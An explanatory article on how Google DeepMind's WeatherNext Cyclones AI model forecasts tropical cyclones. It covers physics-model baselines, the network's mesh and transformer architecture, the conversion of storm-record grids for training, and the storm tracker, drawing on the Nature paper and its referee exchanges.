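# How Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones model generates its forecasts

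## What a cyclone forecast contains and how physics models produce one

WeatherNext Cyclones (WN-C) is an artificial intelligence model from Google DeepMind that forecasts tropical cyclones, the rotating storms called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific. Starting from the current state of the global atmosphere, it produces between 50 and 1,000 possible versions of the next 15 days, each with the path, strength and size of the storms in it. *WeatherNext* (2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the model, reports that tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people and caused $1.4 trillion in economic losses over the past 50 years. Forecasters have long relied on physics models, programs that solve the equations of atmospheric motion, and WN-C still depends on one for its starting point.

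### What forecasters need to know

A storm forecast consists of a few numbers for each future time. The track is the series of positions of the storm's centre. Intensity is the maximum sustained wind speed near the surface, in knots (one knot is 1.85 km/h). US agencies average the wind over one minute and some other agencies over ten, so the same storm can have two official intensities. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* paper on WN-C, uses the US figures for every ocean.

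A forecast also describes the storm's size, since two storms with the same track and intensity can damage very different amounts of land. Forecasters divide the area around the centre into four quadrants and give the distance to which winds of at least 34, 50 and 64 knots extend in each one. These twelve distances, called wind radii, indicate which stretches of coast will get tropical-storm winds (34 knots, or 63 km/h) and which will get hurricane winds (64 knots, or 119 km/h).

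The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) ranks rapid change in intensity as its most pressing forecast problem, according to the *Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program (HFIP) Annual Report 2024* (Poyer, Komaromi and colleagues, 2025). Rapid intensification is a gain in wind speed of 30 knots or more in 24 hours, and twelve storms in the center's area underwent it in 2024. Forecasters also want to know whether a cluster of thunderstorms will become a cyclone. Forecasts of formation are hard to score because meteorologists have not settled on an exact definition of it, as one anonymous referee notes in the *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* paper.

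Track forecasts have improved steadily. According to Poyer and colleagues, the average 48-hour error of the combined model guidance fell from 110 miles (177 km) in 2007 to 55 miles (89 km) in 2023. By that lead time the NHC has usually issued hurricane watches and is preparing warnings, so a smaller error means fewer people evacuate unnecessarily.

### The starting state

Every forecast begins with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Observations alone are not enough to produce this estimate, because they contain errors and leave large gaps, especially over the oceans. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives about 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control, according to *From space to forecast* by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues.

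The centre fills the gaps with a short forecast that it made from the previous starting state. That forecast already contains information from earlier observations, and the centre corrects it towards the new ones. Meteorologists call this procedure data assimilation. The result is an analysis, a complete gridded estimate of the atmosphere at one moment.

ECMWF's method runs the short forecast through a window of time and compares it with observations at the place and time of each measurement. It then adjusts the forecast's starting conditions to reduce the mismatch, and repeats the process. The corrections must respect the physical laws of the atmosphere, and their size depends on the uncertainty in the observations and in the forecast, according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on data assimilation. Applying one fixed assimilation system to decades of old observations produces a reanalysis, a consistent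 record of past weather.

WN-C learned from both products, a reanalysis and more recent ECMWF analyses, and it starts each live forecast from an ECMWF analysis. It does no assimilation itself. For this reason, a referee objected to an early draft that presented the model as a leap towards systems that handle assimilation and forecasting together, and suggested describing it as an efficient ensemble model that starts from analyses. That description is accurate. Because WN-C starts from a physics-based analysis, any weakness in that analysis passes into its forecast.

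### Stepping the equations forward

A physics model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, humidity, wind and a few other quantities for each. The equations of motion give the rate at which each quantity changes as air flows in from neighbouring boxes, pressure differences accelerate it, and condensing water vapour warms it. The model uses these rates to calculate the values in every box a short time later, then repeats the process from the new values.

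The time step has to be short. A July 2024 upgrade cut it from 90 seconds to 72 in one version of HAFS, the US hurricane model, according to the National Weather Service's *Upgrade to Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS)* (2024). With 72-second steps, a full HAFS forecast of five and a quarter days takes 6,300 steps.

A global model's grid boxes are too large to represent much of the weather, including turbulent eddies, individual clouds and the droplets inside them. The model estimates their combined effect from the box averages, using formulas called parametrisations. These formulas are approximations, and their errors add to the errors already in the analysis.

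Both kinds of error matter because the atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error can grow until it completely changes the forecast. A single run gives one possible future and no indication of how far to trust it. Forecasting centres therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts, called members, that start from the same time but are made with slight variations. Forecasters can be fairly confident of a storm's track if most members show it reaching the same stretch of coast, but not if the predicted tracks are spread across a thousand kilometres.

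### How ENS makes its members differ

ENS, ECMWF's global ensemble, is the physics benchmark for WN-C's track forecasts. According to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), it has 51 members (50 altered and one unaltered control) and runs them to 15 days with 137 vertical levels. Its grid points are about 9 km apart, but they were roughly twice as far apart until 27 June 2023, partway through the first year on which Alet and colleagues tested WN-C.

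The members differ for three reasons, and the first is the assimilation itself. ECMWF runs 50 assimilations in parallel. In each one, it adds random noise to the observations, scaled to their estimated errors, and varies the forecast model and conditions such as sea-surface temperature. This produces 50 slightly different analyses, all plausible given the observations.

ECMWF's experiments indicated that these differences alone do not sample the starting uncertainty reliably. The state of the model has around a billion dimensions, and 50 random draws can easily miss the few directions in which errors grow fastest. The members would then stay close together and the forecast would look more certain than it was. So ECMWF adds a second set of changes, singular vectors, which are the patterns of small disturbance that grow most over the next 48 hours. If x is a disturbance to the starting state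 and M is the linearised model that carries it forward, the leading singular vector is the x that maximises

|Mx|² / |x|²

where the bars measure total energy. The next vector maximises the same ratio among patterns independent of the first, and so on. ECMWF computes 50 of them for the part of each hemisphere outside the tropics and five for each of up to six tropical areas, then adds a random combination to each member.

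The third source is the physics. Since November 2024, ECMWF has randomly varied 27 uncertain elements inside the parametrisations, including those for convection, clouds, radiation and turbulent mixing. The variations form smooth patterns that extend over 1,000 to 3,000 km and persist for days to weeks, so neighbouring boxes get similar changes. For nearly all of 2023 and 2024, the years covered by most published comparisons with WN-C, ECMWF used an older scheme that randomly scaled the combined output of the parametrisations.

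Centring the 50 analyses on the control can be difficult when a storm is compact. In some cases the procedure produced members whose cyclone had two centres, and ECMWF's *Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA)* page has an example from Cyclone Freddy in February 2023. ECMWF changed the procedure in May 2026 so that it shifts only the large-scale fields.

### HAFS and its moving grid

The Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS) is a regional model of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) that concentrates its computing power on the storm. When it entered service in June 2023, it had a regional grid with 6 km spacing and, within it, a nest with 2 km spacing that follows the cyclone. In July 2024, one of its two versions, HAFS-A, moved to spacings of 5.4 km and 1.8 km, while the other, HAFS-B, kept the original spacings. Alet and colleagues use HAFS-A as their main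 regional benchmark. The global US model supplies the starting atmosphere and, every three hours, the conditions at the edge of the regional grid, according to the HAFS documentation's *Technical Overview*.

*Implementation of storm-following nest for the next-generation Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System* (Ramstrom, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the nest moves. At set intervals, an algorithm locates the storm's centre and determines whether the nest should move. If so, the nest shifts by one box of the coarse grid. The program fills the new fine boxes along the leading edge by interpolating from the coarse ones, and it shifts the rest of the fine data across unchanged. Terrain and coastlines come from files at the nest's full resolution, so islands are represented in detail. The nest also passes its results back to the coarse grid, so the storm's core can affect its surroundings.

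### What a fine grid costs

Models need a fine grid to represent a cyclone's inner core because the core is so small. The eye of a mature storm can be less than 5 km across, and the eyewall, the ring of violent thunderstorms around it, is narrow too. According to Ramstrom and colleagues, representing these features requires a grid spacing of 3 km or less. On a 9 km grid, the smallest eyes would fit inside a single box.

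A 2 km grid has about 20 times as many boxes per unit of area as a 9 km grid, and finer grids generally also need shorter time steps. Running a 2 km grid over the whole globe would take longer than forecasters have, Ramstrom, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023) told a forecasting workshop. But the winds that steer a storm belong to weather systems thousands of kilometres wide, which favours a global model. Google DeepMind describes a trade-off in which coarser global models are better at predicting a storm's track and fine local models are better at predicting its intensity.

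A referee found a similar passage in the draft paper muddled. The referee pointed out that a good forecast needs both the large-scale flow and the processes in the core, and that centres trade resolution against the number of members. The experimental ensembles show this trade-off. Poyer and colleagues report that NOAA ran a 31-member version of HAFS on a commercial cloud service in 2024, but with a grid spacing of 4 km, about twice that of the single operational run. The US Navy makes a similar compromise in a system with 11 members and 4 km nests. Ramstrom and colleagues report that the spread of its members is about right for track but too small for intensity.

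WN-C has a grid spacing of about 28 km, three times coarser than that of ENS, yet it predicts intensity and wind radii in addition to track, so it does not fit on this scale. Google DeepMind says it is an open research question why the model is accurate at this resolution.

### Where WeatherNext Cyclones came from

*Nature* published the paper on 6 August 2026. Most of its 32 authors work at Google DeepMind or Google Research, but nine come from the NHC, the UK Met Office and the Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere (CIRA) at Colorado State University, so some of the model's intended users helped write the paper. The first draft sent to referees called the model CycloneCast. By then, its forecasts had been public on Google's Weather Lab website since 12 June 2025, and forecasters at the NHC and the Met Office used them in real time during that year's season. The 2025 forecasts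 are labelled FNV3, or GDMI for the version that the NHC processed further, according to Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones* page.

The design descends from two earlier Google DeepMind models. GraphCast made a single forecast with a neural network that passes information between points on the globe, and GenCast produced an ensemble by starting each forecast step from random noise and gradually removing it. In June 2025, Alet, Price and colleagues replaced the gradual removal with a single pass through a randomly altered network, a method they named the functional generative network (FGN) in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. WN-C is that model with storm records added to its training, and the *Nature* paper incorporated the preprint. WeatherNext 2, a general weather model that Google put into operation in October 2025, is a later update from the same family.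 In August 2026, Google released the code and trained weights of WN-C and WeatherNext 2, together with a small version, WeatherNext 2-mini, that runs in a free online notebook. Google says the code has an Apache 2.0 licence and the other materials have a Creative Commons licence. The referees had much less, and one complained in the second round of review that the code still lacked the network's architecture and weights.

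## One six-hour step through the network

WN-C builds a 15-day forecast from 60 steps of six hours each. In each step, a neural network takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, and outputs the weather six hours after the later one, along with the properties of any tropical cyclones. A forecast that starts at 12:00 UTC begins with ECMWF's analyses for 06:00 and 12:00, and its first step produces the weather at 18:00.

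### The input and output

The snapshots are on a grid with a point every quarter of a degree of latitude and longitude. The grid has 721 rows from pole to pole and 1,440 points in each row, for a total of 1,038,240 points. Neighbouring points are about 28 km apart at the equator, and those within a row get closer together towards the poles.

Each snapshot gives six quantities at 13 levels above every point: temperature, humidity, geopotential, and the eastward, northward and vertical components of the wind. The levels are surfaces of equal pressure, from 1,000 hectopascals (hPa) near the ground to 50 hPa at a height of about 20 km. The height of each surface varies with the weather, and geopotential indicates that height at each point. Five more quantities describe conditions at or near the Earth's surface: the air temperature at 2 metres, the eastward and northward wind at 10 metres, the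 air pressure adjusted to sea level, and the sea surface temperature. Each snapshot therefore has 83 values per point, and the two snapshots together have about 172 million values.

The network also receives inputs that it does not have to predict: the height of the ground, a map of land and sea, the latitude and longitude of each point, the local time of day and the time of year.

The output has one more surface quantity, the precipitation of the past six hours. Alet and colleagues left it out of the input because ECMWF's operational analyses always give it as zero. Precipitation accumulates over the course of a forecast, and at the start none has accumulated yet. The network therefore predicts 84 weather values at each point, and the size of one predicted state is

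(6 × 13 + 6) × 721 × 1,440 = 87,212,160

The storm properties come in addition, as extra grids over the same points.

This input describes the atmosphere in less detail than physics models do; ENS, for example, has about ten times as many levels. The input to WN-C contains no clouds, no soil moisture and nothing about the ocean below its surface. It also omits the official wind speed estimate for any existing storm, so the network has to infer a hurricane's strength from the coarse weather data in and around it. The earlier snapshot can make up for some of the missing information because it shows how the weather has been changing.

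### From the grid to a mesh

The latitude-longitude grid has over a million points and crowds them together near the poles, so the network does most of its computation on a coarser, more even mesh. An encoder transfers the weather data from the grid to the mesh, a processor does the main calculation there, and a decoder transfers the result back to the grid. GenCast has the same arrangement.

The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. Adding a point at the middle of each edge splits every triangle into four, and moving the new points outwards onto a sphere makes the shape rounder. After r rounds of this, the number of corners, or nodes, is

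10 × 4ʳ + 2

WN-C uses six rounds, which give 40,962 nodes. The nodes are about 120 km apart on the Earth's surface, with one node for every 25 grid points.

The encoder moves information from the grid to the mesh by message passing. Links connect the grid points to nearby mesh nodes. For each link, a small neural network takes the information at the grid point and four numbers that describe the link, and computes a list of numbers, the message. Each mesh node adds up the messages that reach it, and another small network turns the total into a list of 768 numbers for that node. For a node m, this is

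hₘ = g(sₘ, Σᵢ f(xᵢ, eᵢₘ))

where xᵢ is the information at grid point i, eᵢₘ describes the link from i to m, sₘ is what the node has at the outset (including the time of year), and f and g are the small networks. The 768 numbers in hₘ have no assigned meanings such as temperature or wind. Training determines what they represent. Over the whole mesh there are about 31 million of them, less than a fifth as many as in the two snapshots, so the encoder has to compress the weather considerably.

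WN-C uses the same networks f and g everywhere on the globe, which keeps the model to a manageable size. A network with a separate weight for every pair of input and output values would need about 15 quadrillion weights, whereas each network in WN-C has about 180 million parameters, the numbers set during training.

Because the parameters are shared, the mesh can change without changing them. In their June 2025 preprint on the weather-only version of the model, Alet and colleagues describe first training the network on a one-degree grid, with a mesh built by five rounds of refinement, and then moving the same network to the finer grid and mesh. The finer grid had 16 times as many points and the finer mesh four times as many nodes, so each node received about four times as many messages. The team divided the sum of the messages by four to keep it at its earlier scale.

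### Attention on the mesh

Air in a 250 km/h jet stream travels 1,500 km in six hours, more than 12 times the distance between neighbouring mesh nodes. WN-C's processor therefore has to combine information from places far apart. It does this with a 24-layer graph transformer, which adapts the network design behind large language models to work on the nodes of a mesh.

The main operation in each layer is attention. Every node computes three lists from its current numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The layer compares the query of node i with the keys of other nodes, and the better the match with node j, the more weight it gives to that node's value:

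aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query, and the division makes the weights for node i add up to one. The node then receives the weighted average Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. Every message counts in full in the encoder, but attention weights depend on the weather, so a node in the path of a storm can draw mostly on nodes to its east one day and to its south another.

Each layer has six attention heads, which do this calculation in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. If the heads divide the 768 numbers equally, as is usual, each works with 128. A small network at each node then processes the heads' combined result and passes its output to the next layer. In every pass, a short list of random numbers also adjusts the layers, so two forecasts from the same snapshots differ.

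Training compares only the final output of the 24 layers with the actual weather, so the layers in between can represent whatever helps to get that output right. They don't have to represent the weather at particular times within the six hours, such as every 15 minutes.

The decoder passes messages from the mesh nodes back to the grid points and produces the weather values and storm properties at each point. Alet and colleagues found faint honeycomb patterns in some forecasts that match the structure of the mesh, mostly in the humidity of the upper atmosphere. Their example is a map of humidity at 300 hPa on day 15. Smoother quantities, such as geopotential at 500 hPa, have some excess variation at wavelengths of around 100 km, but it is too weak to see on a map.

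### Learned instead of solved

WN-C forecasts the weather six hours ahead in one pass through its network, whereas HAFS-A takes 300 short time steps. WN-C's network contains neither the equations of motion nor any parametrisations.

The developers specified the network's structure and a measure of error. Training then adjusted the parameters until the outputs came close to what had followed in thousands of past situations. The later analysis in each example includes the effects of thunderstorms, turbulence and everything else that happened in the six hours, so the network can learn their usual combined effect on the grid without representing any of them individually.

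The drawback of this structure is that it does not guarantee physical behaviour. A physics model calculates the wind's response to a pressure difference from a formula that holds in any weather. WN-C relies only on the pattern it learned from examples. No step in a forward pass checks that the predicted winds and pressures are consistent with each other, so their consistency has to be tested.

### How the network differs from GenCast's

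GenCast removes noise gradually, so its network also takes in a noisy version of the state it is predicting. It needs about 40 passes to finish one forecast step, according to the replies to reviewers in the *Peer Review File*. WN-C takes only the two snapshots and outputs a finished state directly. Its network is also larger, and each step advances the forecast by six hours, half as far as a GenCast step.

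| | GenCast | WN-C |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the network per step | about 40 | 1 |
| Length of a step | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Numbers at each mesh node | 512 | 768 |
| Transformer layers | 16 | 24 |
| Attention heads per layer | 4 | 6 |
| Parameters per network | about 57 million | about 180 million |
| Separately trained networks | 1 | 4 |

Some smaller changes save computing time and memory. In GenCast, a message from the grid to the mesh depends on both the sending point and the receiving node. Alet and colleagues removed the receiving node and found no loss of accuracy. WN-C also expands the four numbers that describe each link into a list of only 32, compared with 512 in GenCast. This didn't make the forecasts worse either.

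The larger network accounts for only part of WN-C's advantage over GenCast. For the preprint, Alet and colleagues trained a reduced version on single steps only, with one network instead of four and with GenCast's width, number of layers and 12-hour step. It beat GenCast on more than 90% of the combinations of variable, level and lead time, by an average of 2.7% on a standard score for ensembles. Training this network on sequences of several steps raised its average lead to 4%. The full weather-only model, with four larger networks and six-hour steps, reached 6.5%.

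Shorter steps are particularly useful for following storms. A version of the full model with 12-hour steps had larger average track errors than the six-hour version. The team thinks part of the difference comes from the tracking software, which connects a storm's successive positions and makes fewer mistakes when they are closer together. Beyond two days ahead, the 12-hour version still had smaller track errors than GenCast.

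### From one step to 15 days

Let X(t) be the weather and C(t) the storm properties after t steps, so that X(0) is the latest analysis and X(−1) is the one from six hours before. An ensemble forecast should consist of samples from the joint probability distribution of everything that could happen over the next T steps. WN-C treats this distribution as a product of one-step terms:

p(X(1), C(1), …, X(T), C(T) | X(0), X(−1)) = ∏ p(X(t), C(t) | X(t−1), X(t−2))

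The product runs from t = 1 to T, where T is 60 for a 15-day forecast. The formula relies on the assumption that the two most recent states hold all the past information useful for predicting the next one. Under this assumption, a network that can sample from one term can produce the whole forecast by sampling from each term in turn.

For the forecast that starts at 12:00, the second step takes the 12:00 analysis and the predicted weather for 18:00, and produces the weather at midnight. From the third step onwards, both input snapshots are the model's own predictions. Repeatedly feeding predictions back into the model is called a rollout. Between steps, the code for a version of the sister model WeatherNext 2 on Hugging Face drops the oldest snapshot, adds the new one, and recalculates the time of day and time of year. It also discards the precipitation and the storm properties, since the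 network does not take them as input. After 60 steps, one ensemble member contains about 5.2 billion weather values. The next member starts from the same two analyses but uses different random numbers.

A rollout feeds the network's errors back into it, so a small fault in one step can build up over the following ones. During development, one of the networks Alet and colleagues trained produced a number of unstable forecasts for 2022. They noticed the problem in the power spectra, which measure how much variation the weather maps contain at each length scale, and replaced the network with one trained from a different random start. A referee later asked whether forecasts from such a model might drift away from realistic weather in longer rollouts. Alet and colleagues replied that WN-C was consistently stable over its 15 days and that they had not investigated longer periods. Fifteen days is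 enough for a cyclone forecast, but the faulty network shows that the design does not guarantee stability, so developers have to check each newly trained network.

### Storm properties have no effect on later steps

In the formula above, C appears only on the left of each vertical bar, which means that the network never receives its own storm predictions as input. A storm's predicted wind speed at 18:00 therefore has no direct influence on its predicted wind speed at midnight. The network produces the storm properties and the weather map for 18:00 in the same pass, from the snapshots for 06:00 and 12:00, rather than calculating the storm properties from the finished map.

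Storms can still affect the weather around them, because a cyclone is also part of X. It appears there as a centre of low pressure with winds circling it, and the network carries this coarse vortex forward from step to step. Only the finer information in C is lost. If the model predicts winds of 130 knots for a storm whose strongest winds on the 28 km grid are 70 knots, the network starts the next step from the 70-knot vortex and has to infer the higher figure again.

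One referee concluded that the system was best understood as a global weather forecast with a cyclone diagnostic attached, and objected to the phrase "paradigm shift" in the draft. The researchers agreed that the storm predictions (C) do not influence the weather predictions (X) while the model is running. Training can create an influence, because it also uses errors in the storm predictions to adjust the parts of the network that predict the weather, but this improved the predicted storm tracks only marginally.

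The same referee worried that storm properties might jump from one time to the next, since the prediction at each step does not depend on the previous one. The concern is reasonable because the network draws new random numbers at every step. If some of the uncertainty about a storm's intensity is not reflected in the weather grid, the model samples that part again every six hours. In a real storm, however, an eyewall that is stronger than expected from the surrounding weather tends to stay that way for a while.

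The paper gives two reasons for leaving the storm's previous properties out of the network's input. First, it argues that the two weather snapshots contain enough information about the storm, and cites the accuracy of the forecasts as support. Second, the network learned from best tracks, which forecasters revise after the event, but a live forecast would have to start from storm reports issued in real time, which have different characteristics and errors. A network that had learned to rely on previous storm properties could do worse with these less reliable reports. The paper adds that the predicted atmosphere changes smoothly and that the tracker looks for each storm close to its last position, which both help keep the storm's history continuous.

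The team had only indirect evidence that the results are continuous enough. If predicted wind speeds jumped about at random, the model would often forecast rapid intensification that did not happen, and the team did not find this. The team also maps the total area that a storm's winds are likely to reach, filling in the storm's path between its six-hourly positions. Large jumps would make this area unrealistically wide, which the team did not see either. They also reported that no forecaster had complained of discontinuities since the model went into operation.

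This evidence makes large and frequent jumps unlikely. It is much weaker evidence against small jumps, because a wind speed that wavered by 10 knots from step to step would rarely produce a false case of rapid intensification, and the authors tested rapid intensification only over the first 24 hours of each forecast. A direct test would compare six-hourly changes in predicted wind speed with those in the storm records, but the reply does not include one. The authors acknowledged that they could not rule out minor inconsistencies and suggested that giving the network the previous storm properties might help.

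Some jumps in position did occur in the live forecasts. According to the paper's Supplementary Information, Alet and colleagues upgraded the tracker on 25 September 2025, more than three months after the public forecasts began, adding a pruning step, among other changes, to deal with "tracker jumps". The network stayed the same. The fix suggests that at least some of the jumps arose when the tracker connected the storm positions, and that better tracking could remove them without changing how the network predicts C.

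## Turning storm records into grids, and grids back into tracks

WN-C learned about storms from a table. Each row gives one storm's position at one time and, where forecasters could estimate them, its wind speed, central pressure and wind radii. The table takes up about 10 megabytes and covers fewer than 5,000 storms, whereas the weather data takes up about 20 terabytes. The network reads and writes only global grids, so Alet and colleagues had to convert the table into grids for training and convert the predicted grids back into a table for forecasters.

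Other weather models, including AI models, usually predict the weather without learning from storm tables, and a separate program then searches the predicted maps for storms. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2025), the paper on GenCast, describes one such program, TempestExtremes, which finds places where a minimum in sea-level pressure coincides with a warm core higher up and joins them into tracks. In 2017, researchers tuned its settings so that the tracks it found in reanalyses closely matched the observed ones.

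A tracker like this cannot help train the network. Training depends on calculating how a tiny change in each parameter would change the error, but a tracker makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether two pressure minima belong to the same storm. A tiny change in the weather map usually changes none of these decisions and occasionally reverses one, so the error in the track gives little indication of how to adjust the parameters. The team instead converted the storm records into grids, trained the network to predict those grids, and ran its own tracker only on the finished forecasts.

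### The storm archive

The table comes from the International Best Track Archive for Climate Stewardship (IBTrACS), which collects best tracks from weather agencies around the world. The agencies report at 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00 UTC, and the archive interpolates between those times to give an entry every three hours. The team kept only the six-hourly entries, which also match the length of WN-C's steps.

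Alet and colleagues took all positions and properties from the archive's US columns, which come from the NHC and the Joint Typhoon Warning Center, a US military centre. This gives winds averaged over one minute for every ocean, but WN-C therefore predicts what US forecasters would record, even where another country's agency is responsible for warnings. Forecasters who use ten-minute averages have to convert the model's figures before comparing them with their own. Several agencies had asked the team about this choice, according to the *Peer Review File*.

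The team found a use for some of the other agencies' wind speeds too. For agencies in China, India, Réunion and Australia, it fitted a straight line that estimates the US figure from the agency's own. The fit used cases from 1979 to 2015 in which both had recorded the same storm at the same time. An all-provider wind speed then combines whatever figures exist for an entry:

w = (1/|A|) Σ max(fₐ(wₐ), 0)

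Here A is the set of agencies with a figure, wₐ is the figure from agency a, and fₐ is the line for that agency. The network learned to predict this combined value as an additional property, which can provide a wind speed for training when the US column is empty. The team did not evaluate these predictions.

The quality of the records varies between oceans and between storm properties. One referee asked whether the model might wrongly apply what it had learned from well-documented North Atlantic storms to storms in the Indian Ocean. The authors called this a valid concern, but replied that the weather data is equally good everywhere and that WN-C had improved on the other models in all oceans in 2023 and 2024. These test results are less reassuring than they seem, because the team used the same US records for training and testing. If those records underestimate storms in one ocean, a model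 that has learned to underestimate them there will score well.

Records of the radius of maximum wind, the distance from a storm's centre to its strongest winds, are particularly poor. Another referee pointed out that the NHC began checking its Atlantic values after each season only in 2021, so most of the values in the training data are questionable. WN-C still predicts this radius, and in a comparison the authors showed the referees, it did better than HAFS and ENS at all lead times. They left the result out of the paper because they had too few observations and doubted the accuracy of the ones they had.

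### Gaps in the records

Some rows lack a value for one or more properties. The team left gaps in wind speed, central pressure and the radius of maximum wind unfilled. The network learns nothing about a missing property from that row, but it still learns from the storm's position and its other properties.

Wind radii needed more care because an empty entry can mean either zero or missing data. Some forecasters, for example, leave the 64-knot radii empty when a storm has no 64-knot winds. The storm's maximum wind speed often shows which meaning is correct. If it is 45 knots, the storm has no winds of 50 or 64 knots, so all eight radii for those speeds must be zero. The team filled in these zeros before training. Without them, the network would have had fewer weak storms from which to learn that these radii can be zero.

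About 1–2% of the radii in the test data were still missing after this step. As a result, the team can't check the model's predictions of damaging wind at some places, because nobody knows whether the wind there reached the threshold. For each missing quadrant, the team marks a quarter of a disc around the storm as unknown. The disc's radius is 1,500 km for 34-knot winds, 750 km for 50-knot winds and 600 km for 64-knot winds, slightly more than the largest values recorded since 1980. The team leaves out places in the unknown area unless a known quadrant covers them, in which case they count as hit.

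### Bumps for position, discs for strength

The team turned each row into two kinds of grid. The existence grid shows where the storms are. It has a smooth bump at each storm's centre, and the value at a grid point p is

E(p) = Σₙ exp(−d(p, cₙ)² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance over the Earth's surface from p to the centre cₙ of storm n, and ℓ is 120 km. For a single storm, the value is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at a distance of 120 km and 0.14 at 240 km. Alet and colleagues call it an existence probability, but the values around one storm add up to more than 100, so it can't literally be the chance that the centre lies in a particular cell. It works more like a score for how close the storm is.

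The idea of marking a storm's centre with a bump comes from computer vision, where programs locate objects in images. If the grid had a 1 at the centre and zeros everywhere else, a forecast that missed the centre by 28 km would get the same error as one that missed it by 2,800 km. With bumps, the forecast that misses by 28 km overlaps the true bump almost completely and gets a small error, so the network can improve its positions gradually.

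The bumps only tell the network whether a storm is present and exactly where. When a referee suggested that they might also address the shortage of storm data, the authors replied that they don't, and that training on weather data at the same time helps with the shortage.

The property grids, one for each property, show how strong a storm centred at a given point would be. For a storm with winds of 90 knots, the team writes 90 at every grid point within 120 km of the centre and leaves the rest of the grid blank unless there are other storms. Near the equator, this disc covers about 60 of the roughly one million grid points. The number describes the storm as a whole rather than the wind at each point, since the real wind varies greatly over 120 km.

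The wind radii work the same way. One grid holds how far 34-knot winds extend in the north-east quadrant, another holds the distance for the south-east quadrant, and so on for all 12. The released model has 16 storm grids, according to Hugging Face: existence, wind speed, central pressure, the radius of maximum wind and the 12 wind radii. The paper also lists the all-provider wind speed as a predicted variable.

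An invented storm shows how the grids fit together. Suppose its centre lies exactly on a grid point, its maximum wind is 90 knots, and the points in its row are 28 km apart. Going east from the centre, the training grids contain these values:

| Distance from centre (km) | 0 | 28 | 56 | 84 | 112 | 140 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
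| Wind speed (knots) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | blank | blank |

The existence values fall off smoothly and continue past the edge of the disc, while the wind speed stays constant and then stops.

### Why the blanks do not reveal the storm's position

Although the grid is blank except around storms, the network can't use it to locate them, because it never receives the grid as input. It receives only the two weather snapshots and has to predict a wind speed for every grid point on the globe, including points in the Sahara. Training then compares these predictions with the record inside the discs and ignores them everywhere else.

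Leaving the area outside the disc blank works better than filling it with zeros because the network can predict a storm's strength separately from the chance that it reaches a given point. For example, it can predict that a storm is unlikely to reach a certain place but would have winds of 120 knots if it did. With zeros, the predicted wind speed at a point would depend on both whether a storm was there and how strong it was, so uncertainty about the storm's position would affect its predicted strength.

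The authors think this would be harder in a diffusion model such as GenCast, which removes noise gradually. During training, a diffusion model takes in a noisy version of the correct answer, so the property grids would become part of its input. A network can't do arithmetic with blanks, so the developers would have to fill them with a placeholder number. If that number lay outside the normal range, say a wind speed of −1,000 knots, the network could easily locate the storm from the disc of ordinary values. It would learn to rely on a clue that isn't available in a real forecast, where the correct answer doesn't exist yet.

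The authors see a similar difficulty with autoencoders, networks that compress the correct answer and then reconstruct it, because it is hard to supply the intensity at a location without also supplying the location. Both arguments appear in their replies in the *Peer Review File*, without a supporting experiment. They say a diffusion model could probably be made to work with heavy tuning or changes to the network, so the advantage they describe is convenience.

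### The choice of 120 km

The same distance, 120 km, sets both the width of the bumps and the radius of the discs. A referee described it as central to many of the paper's results and asked the authors to test other values. The authors gave three reasons for their choice. A disc of this size contains enough grid points to give the network a robust training signal. In the historical record, storms active at the same time are always more than 240 km apart, so their discs don't overlap. ECMWF and the NHC also use discs of about this size to check their own wind probabilities.

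The existence formula adds the bumps of different storms together, so two equal bumps with ℓ = 120 km merge into a single peak if their centres are within the same 240 km limit. Farther apart, they have separate peaks, though at 300 km each peak is still about 18 km too close to the other storm. Such cases are rare and occur mainly when two cyclones circle each other, which is called the Fujiwhara effect. The authors said they had not seen bumps merge in the forecasts.

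The developers never tried a distance other than 120 km, because each new value would require expensive retraining. Instead, they gave the referee results from an older version of the tracker and from TempestExtremes running on WN-C's weather maps. These comparisons are informative about trackers, but neither varies the distance, so its effect on the forecasts remains unknown. The reasons for choosing 120 km are sensible, and the model works well with it. Still, a smaller disc might give sharper positions, or a larger one might make the property grids more reliable when the predicted position is slightly wrong.

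### Following a storm through the forecast

The tracker turns the network's grids back into a table, working on each ensemble member separately. For storms that already exist, it starts from their known positions, which come from IBTrACS in tests on past seasons. IBTrACS isn't available in time for live forecasts, so those use TCVitals, the brief reports on active storms that US forecasters issue in real time. Google's guide to Weather Lab lists the same two sources for the observed tracks on the site.

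The tracker therefore has a slightly easier start in the historical tests, where it receives positions that forecasters corrected after the event. Using these positions can change which bump the tracker follows at the beginning, but not the network's output.

From the known position, the tracker moves to the existence grid for six hours later and looks for a bump near the storm's last position. It ignores candidates with an existence value below 0.3. To keep the track on a bump, it also requires the existence values within a fixed distance of the chosen position to add up to a minimum total. If a storm's bump fades, the storm drops out of that member's forecast.

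The 0.3 threshold is a rule of thumb. When a referee asked for a justification, the authors explained that a perfect bump peaks at 1, so a threshold of 0.3 quickly rules out weak candidates. A perfect bump falls to 0.3 at 186 km from its centre. The authors did not report how a different threshold would change the forecasts. A higher one would presumably end more tracks early, and a lower one would continue tracking more doubtful storms.

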